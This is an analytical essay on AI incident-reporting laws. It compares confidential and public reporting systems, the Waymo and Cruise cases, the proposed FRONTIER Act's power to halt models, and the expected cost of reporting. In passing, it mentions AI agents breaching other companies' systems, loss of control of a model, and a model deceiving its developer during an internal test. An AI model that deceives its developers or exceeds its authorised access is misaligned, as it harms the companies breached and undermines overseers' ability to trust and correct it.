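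Suppose a fault in a widely used model has a 1 in 50 chance of causing harm each time it occurs. There is an 82% chance that its first ten occurrences harm nobody. In that case, if the developer detected all ten, the authorities would receive ten reports under a law that covers near misses and none under a law that covers only harm. After 34 occurrences, there is still about an even chance that the harm-only law would have produced no reports.

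The wider law would place a greater burden on developers that caused no harm and on those that looked hardest for problems. It could also produce so many reports of familiar events that officials overlooked an important one. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that reveal something new about the risk, such as an unexpected capability or a failed safeguard. Regulators could stop requiring reports of a type of event once they understood it well.

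Short reports for near misses and safe harbors for companies that report candidly would limit the burden on careful developers. Funding the reporting office from general taxes, as California planned to do, would also spare developers with clean records an ongoing cost, and the office would still receive the same warnings.

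## What governments do with reports: secrecy, publication and orders to halt

The same report can take a developer a few hours of staff time or cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on what the government does with it. Governments have five main options, which they can combine.

| What the government does with a report | Main cost it adds for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it confidential | The risk of a leak | NASA's reporting system for aviation |
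| Publishes totals without names | Suspicion, which falls on every developer | California's annual report on AI incidents |
| Publishes it with the company's name | Lost trust | US crash reports for driverless cars |
| Penalizes the company | Fines and legal costs | Data breach laws |
| Orders a halt | Lost sales and idle computers | The proposed FRONTIER Act |

### Learning from incidents or holding companies responsible

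Governments collect reports either to learn how failures happen or to hold companies responsible for them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries and found that a single system rarely serves both goals, because the goals tend to require opposite designs. People admit mistakes more readily to an office that can't punish them, but such an office can do little to hold a company responsible.

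Holding companies responsible can make them safer. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average, perhaps because companies became more careful. But much of what a government could learn comes from events that harmed nobody, and outsiders seldom hear about those. In a hospital study they also cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A system that discourages staff from reporting harmless events would lose most of this information.

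One proposed solution is to run separate systems. A regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious harm, while an agency with no power to punish could collect voluntary reports of near misses.

### How NASA protects pilots who report mistakes

The best-known system of the second kind is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines, pays for the system but leaves NASA to run it. It protects a pilot who reports a mistake in five steps:

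1. The pilot sends a report to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses. To qualify for protection from penalties, the pilot must file within ten days of the mistake or of learning about it.
2. NASA's analysts check whether the report describes an accident or a crime. If it does, the protections don't apply and NASA passes it to the authorities.
3. The analysts may phone the pilot for more details. They then remove the pilot's name and other identifying facts, and send back a dated slip as proof of filing.
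4. NASA adds the anonymous version to a public database, warns the FAA or manufacturers about urgent hazards, and publishes lessons in a bulletin.
5. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if the pilot has the slip, acted inadvertently and competently, and has no violation from the previous five years.

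Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using NASA's reporting system in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He flew into airspace he had been told to avoid because another transmission had drowned out part of an air traffic controller's instruction. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day. He reported the incident because NASA had no interest in blaming him.

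The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. But NASA's involvement doesn't guarantee success. Only 23 of about 800 companies took part in a similar system that NASA runs for American railroads, and some of them later left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI developers may behave more like the railroads. Wei and Heim note that competition discourages developers from sharing information, and that the industry has almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs. The aviation system protects individuals from losing their licenses. It wasn't designed to protect airlines from losing customers, which is closer to what an AI developer fears. Because the protections exclude accidents, aviation's success is evidence for keeping reports of near misses confidential, but not reports of deaths.

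### What the AI laws keep confidential

None of the AI reporting laws protects a developer as fully as NASA protects a pilot. The states' exemptions from public-records requests generally allow an agency to withhold a report but do not require it to. California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may also send reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

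Each state has developers report to a different kind of office. In California it is an emergency agency, the closest of the three to NASA's role, although the state's Attorney General can still sue over violations. In New York it is part of the department that regulates banks and insurers. Illinois sends a copy of the report directly to its Attorney General, who can take the developer to court.

The EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. People can still request Commission documents under the EU's law on public access. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. A developer filing a report therefore can't be certain it will stay secret. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which enforces the Act.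 The FAA avoided this arrangement by having NASA collect aviation safety reports.

Even if a report's contents stay secret, outsiders may find out whether a company filed one. A news story criticized OpenAI for filing no formal report on the RubyGems incident.

### The case against secrecy

Secret reports can leave people exposed to a danger the government already knows about. A hospital using a faulty model needs to know about the fault, and so does a company whose systems the model has entered. Current laws have done little to inform them. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies that the developers' agents had breached.

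The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, proposed an industry-run exchange of AI incident reports that would allow some findings to be published if it was safe. Accascina asked whom publication had to be safe for. He worries that a company could treat damage to its reputation as a danger to the public. He thinks a company should be able to correct errors but shouldn't be the only judge of what is published.

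He proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing their lessons, with narrow, temporary exceptions that somebody else can review. This would give other developers and researchers most of what they need. It would be less useful to a customer deciding which developer to trust, because the published lessons wouldn't name the company. Victims also wouldn't learn whom to ask for compensation.

A government can partly solve this problem by requiring the developer to notify the people affected, separately from its report to the state, as American data breach laws do. The remaining disagreement is about customers who might be at risk but haven't yet been harmed. A prompt warning that names the model would help them more than an anonymous lesson a year later.

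Justin Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, particularly after the breaches of 2026. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without a report from the pilot. The dated slip is valuable because a pilot who keeps quiet may well be caught. An AI developer has less reason to want such protection if nobody outside can see what its models did.

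### Publishing totals without names

Publishing totals is a compromise between secrecy and naming companies. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The annual report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and it will contain very little if no incident qualified in 2026.

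In a small industry, publishing only the total number of incidents can harm companies that had none. Suppose the government announces that one of five developers had an incident, and customers would have withdrawn $50 million of business from that developer if it had been named. If customers suspect all five equally, each might lose $10 million, and the four that had no incident would bear 80% of the loss.

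Those four could protect themselves by announcing they had nothing to report. Customers would then know that the fifth company was responsible, even though the state had named nobody. Grossman and Milgrom described this process, and the state's announcement makes it possible by confirming that somebody had an incident. Anonymous totals would be safer for developers if the law covered enough minor events that every company had some to report.

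### Publishing crashes by name: Waymo and Cruise

The best American example of publishing reports with companies' names is in driverless cars. Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It publishes these reports, although companies can ask it to withhold details they consider confidential. The totals have the same weakness as the AI incident databases, because they don't account for how far each company's cars drive.

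Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has grown quickly under these rules, so publication by name is compatible with very rapid growth. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and, according to Fortune, more than half a million by November 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024 after reports that Waymo's cars had hit objects such as gates and chains, and closed it in 2025 after the company recalled and updated its software.

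Fortune also reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. The company kept most of its business because the state restricted only the roads where the problem occurred.

Its rival Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, suffered much more after a crash in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

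| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2, 2023 | The crash |
| October 3 | Cruise met regulators and filed its first federal report, without describing the dragging |
| October 24 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| October 26 | Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide |
| November | Cruise recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned |
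| December | Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff |
| June 2024 | California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service |

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video at the October 3 meetings but had connection problems. The staff knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that the staff had intended to deceive anyone.

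The three fines came to about $2.1 million. By then, General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The suspension did far more damage than the fines. It came three weeks after the crash, long before any regulator had imposed a penalty, and Cruise had no driverless revenue for the rest of its time as a robotaxi company.

Two cases can't show that candor saved Waymo or that concealment destroyed Cruise. The California department said it suspended Cruise's permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. It might have suspended them even after a complete report, because the car had dragged an injured woman. The department had already told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet that August, after a collision with a fire truck. General Motors later blamed its decision to stop on the cost of expansion and growing competition. Waymo never had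 to report a crash quite like this one, so nobody knows how regulators would have treated it.

The cases show that a regulator can treat an incomplete report as a reason in itself for a halt. A company that leaves out the worst facts to avoid a halt may therefore make one more likely.

### How a report could lead to a halt

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would require developers to report AI incidents and give the government power to stop a model. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require more reports than the states do, because two of its four reporting triggers omit the states' condition that someone died or was injured.

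| Trigger for a report | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |

The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the term. A developer would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It could be fined up to $1 million for each day it failed to report.

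The reports would be confidential, with some gaps. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from federal public-records requests but has no such exemption for incident reports, so the government would have to rely on general exceptions to withhold those, such as the one for confidential business information. Any state attorney general could also sign up to receive the reports and could sue a developer that broke the reporting rules.

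The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. This power would cover development and internal use as well as sales. A report could lead to an order as follows:

1. The developer reports an incident to the Under Secretary.
2. If the developer is very large, the Under Secretary may require an additional assessment by its licensed outside verifier.
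3. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
4. The Secretary may issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
5. The Secretary may then issue a final order for up to 90 days, and may renew it after making a new finding.

The Secretary could also skip the second and third steps and act directly on the report. Under the bill, a report would not automatically lead to an order, and most reportable incidents would fall far below the threshold for one. But the same department would hold both powers, and the Secretary would have to consult the official who receives the reports.

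A developer could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days and would bear the burden of justifying the order. Courts generally couldn't review an order until it became final. The Secretary would have to publish final orders with sensitive details removed, so a confidential report that led to a final order would become at least partly public.

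The FRONTIER Act would also prevent the government from restricting a model on these grounds by any other means. Unlike the withdrawal order of June 2026, an order under the bill would have to describe the circumstances that led to it and the conditions for lifting it.

The FRONTIER Act is not law. In September, the legislation tracker LegiScan listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported on September 17 that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would also replace much of the state reporting system. Rep. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as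 examples of those the act aims to displace (*Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also combines reporting with a power to halt. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and would make companies build the technical means to do so. A developer could face a halt even without either bill. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

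### The expected cost of a report

If a report can lead to a halt, staff time and lost trust are only part of its expected cost. Leaving out the staff time, which is small:

- expected cost of a report = D + h × H

Here D is the reputational loss from disclosure, h is how much the report raises the chance of a halt, and H is the cost of that halt. If the government would have found out anyway, h is close to zero.

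The middle estimate of Anthropic's loss from the June withdrawal order was about $12.7 million a day. At that rate, a 45-day provisional order would cost about $570 million. In the table, the report itself is assumed to cost the company $5 million in lost trust.

| Added chance of a halt | Expected cost of the halt | Total expected cost | Share due to the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5.0 million | 0% |
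| 1 in 1,000 | $0.6 million | $5.6 million | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | $5.7 million | $10.7 million | 53% |
| 1 in 20 | $28.5 million | $33.5 million | 85% |

A 1% chance of a halt therefore has a higher expected cost than everything else involved in reporting. If the report stays confidential and costs only $200,000 in staff and lawyers' time, a chance of about 1 in 2,850 is enough for the halt to be the larger expected cost. Reporting can therefore seem almost free to legislators who count only the paperwork, even when executives who consider the risk of a halt find it very expensive.

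A halt could easily cost more. An order that also stopped development might leave half of Anthropic's research computers idle, which would add about $27 million a day in early 2026, or $1.2 billion over 45 days. A smaller developer might give a halt even more weight than its expected cost, because it could run out of money before the order ended.

Nobody knows the real value of h. None of the three main disclosures of 2026 led to a government halt, but even if each had carried a 20% chance of one, there was still about a 50% chance that none would follow. The June order is weak evidence about the risk of reporting, because it did not follow a report by Anthropic.

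### Whether developers would still report

The risk of a halt discourages reporting only if hiding an incident makes a halt less likely. If outsiders later expose the incident, the developer may face a halt anyway, and regulators may be less willing to trust its promises. For hacked companies, reporting was cheaper than hiding if the chance of exposure was above roughly 20%. The next table shows how halts could change that threshold. It assumes that exposure costs $25 million in lost trust, five times as much as a voluntary report, and that a halt still costs $570 million.

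| Chance of a halt after a report | Chance of a halt after exposure | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2% | 2% | 45% |
| 2% | 10% | 20% |
| 2% | 30% | 8% |

The power to halt makes hiding incidents much more attractive if regulators treat honest and dishonest developers alike (second row), but it encourages reporting if they are much harsher toward a company that hid an incident (last row). Cruise's experience looks more like the last row.

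Punishing concealment harshly won't work for incidents that no outsider would ever discover, such as a model deceiving its developer during an internal test. Even a tiny chance of a halt could persuade the developer to keep quiet about them. The developer could also avoid creating evidence. Wei and Heim cite research on companies that keep fewer records because they fear a court will see them.

Legal protection might make companies more willing to report. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Like GovAI, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbors, in this case from liability for taking part in a reporting system. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary system and get it back gradually if they cooperate in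 good faith. The FRONTIER Act would give its outside verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, but none to developers that report.

A safe harbor can reasonably cover fines and lawsuits, but it can't rule out a government order to halt a model. If a developer reports that its model is about to cause a catastrophe, officials have to be able to stop it. Similarly, in aviation, a pilot's report can prevent a license suspension, but the FAA can still ground an unsafe aircraft.

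Governments can make halts less costly. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order to cover only certain users or uses, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the danger had passed. An order that affected a fifth as much revenue and lasted 15 days would cost about $38 million at the June rate. A 1% chance of such an order would add less than $400,000 to the expected cost of a report, compared with $5.7 million for the full 45-day order. Giving the developer time to fix the problem before ordering a halt could avoid the cost of the halt.

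Governments could also have a separate agency receive reports of near misses, as the FAA does, and let it pass on identifiable information only if it found an imminent danger. Developers would then have less reason to fear that an ordinary report would start an investigation. But the agency might fail to recognize a warning that the department with the power to order a halt would have acted on.

Outside verifiers make governments less reliant on developers' candor. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have access to a very large developer's unredacted records, so a developer hiding an incident from the government would also have to hide it from them. This would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers would have the same duty to report and could face the same halt, but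 no verifier would be likely to notice if they failed to report an incident.
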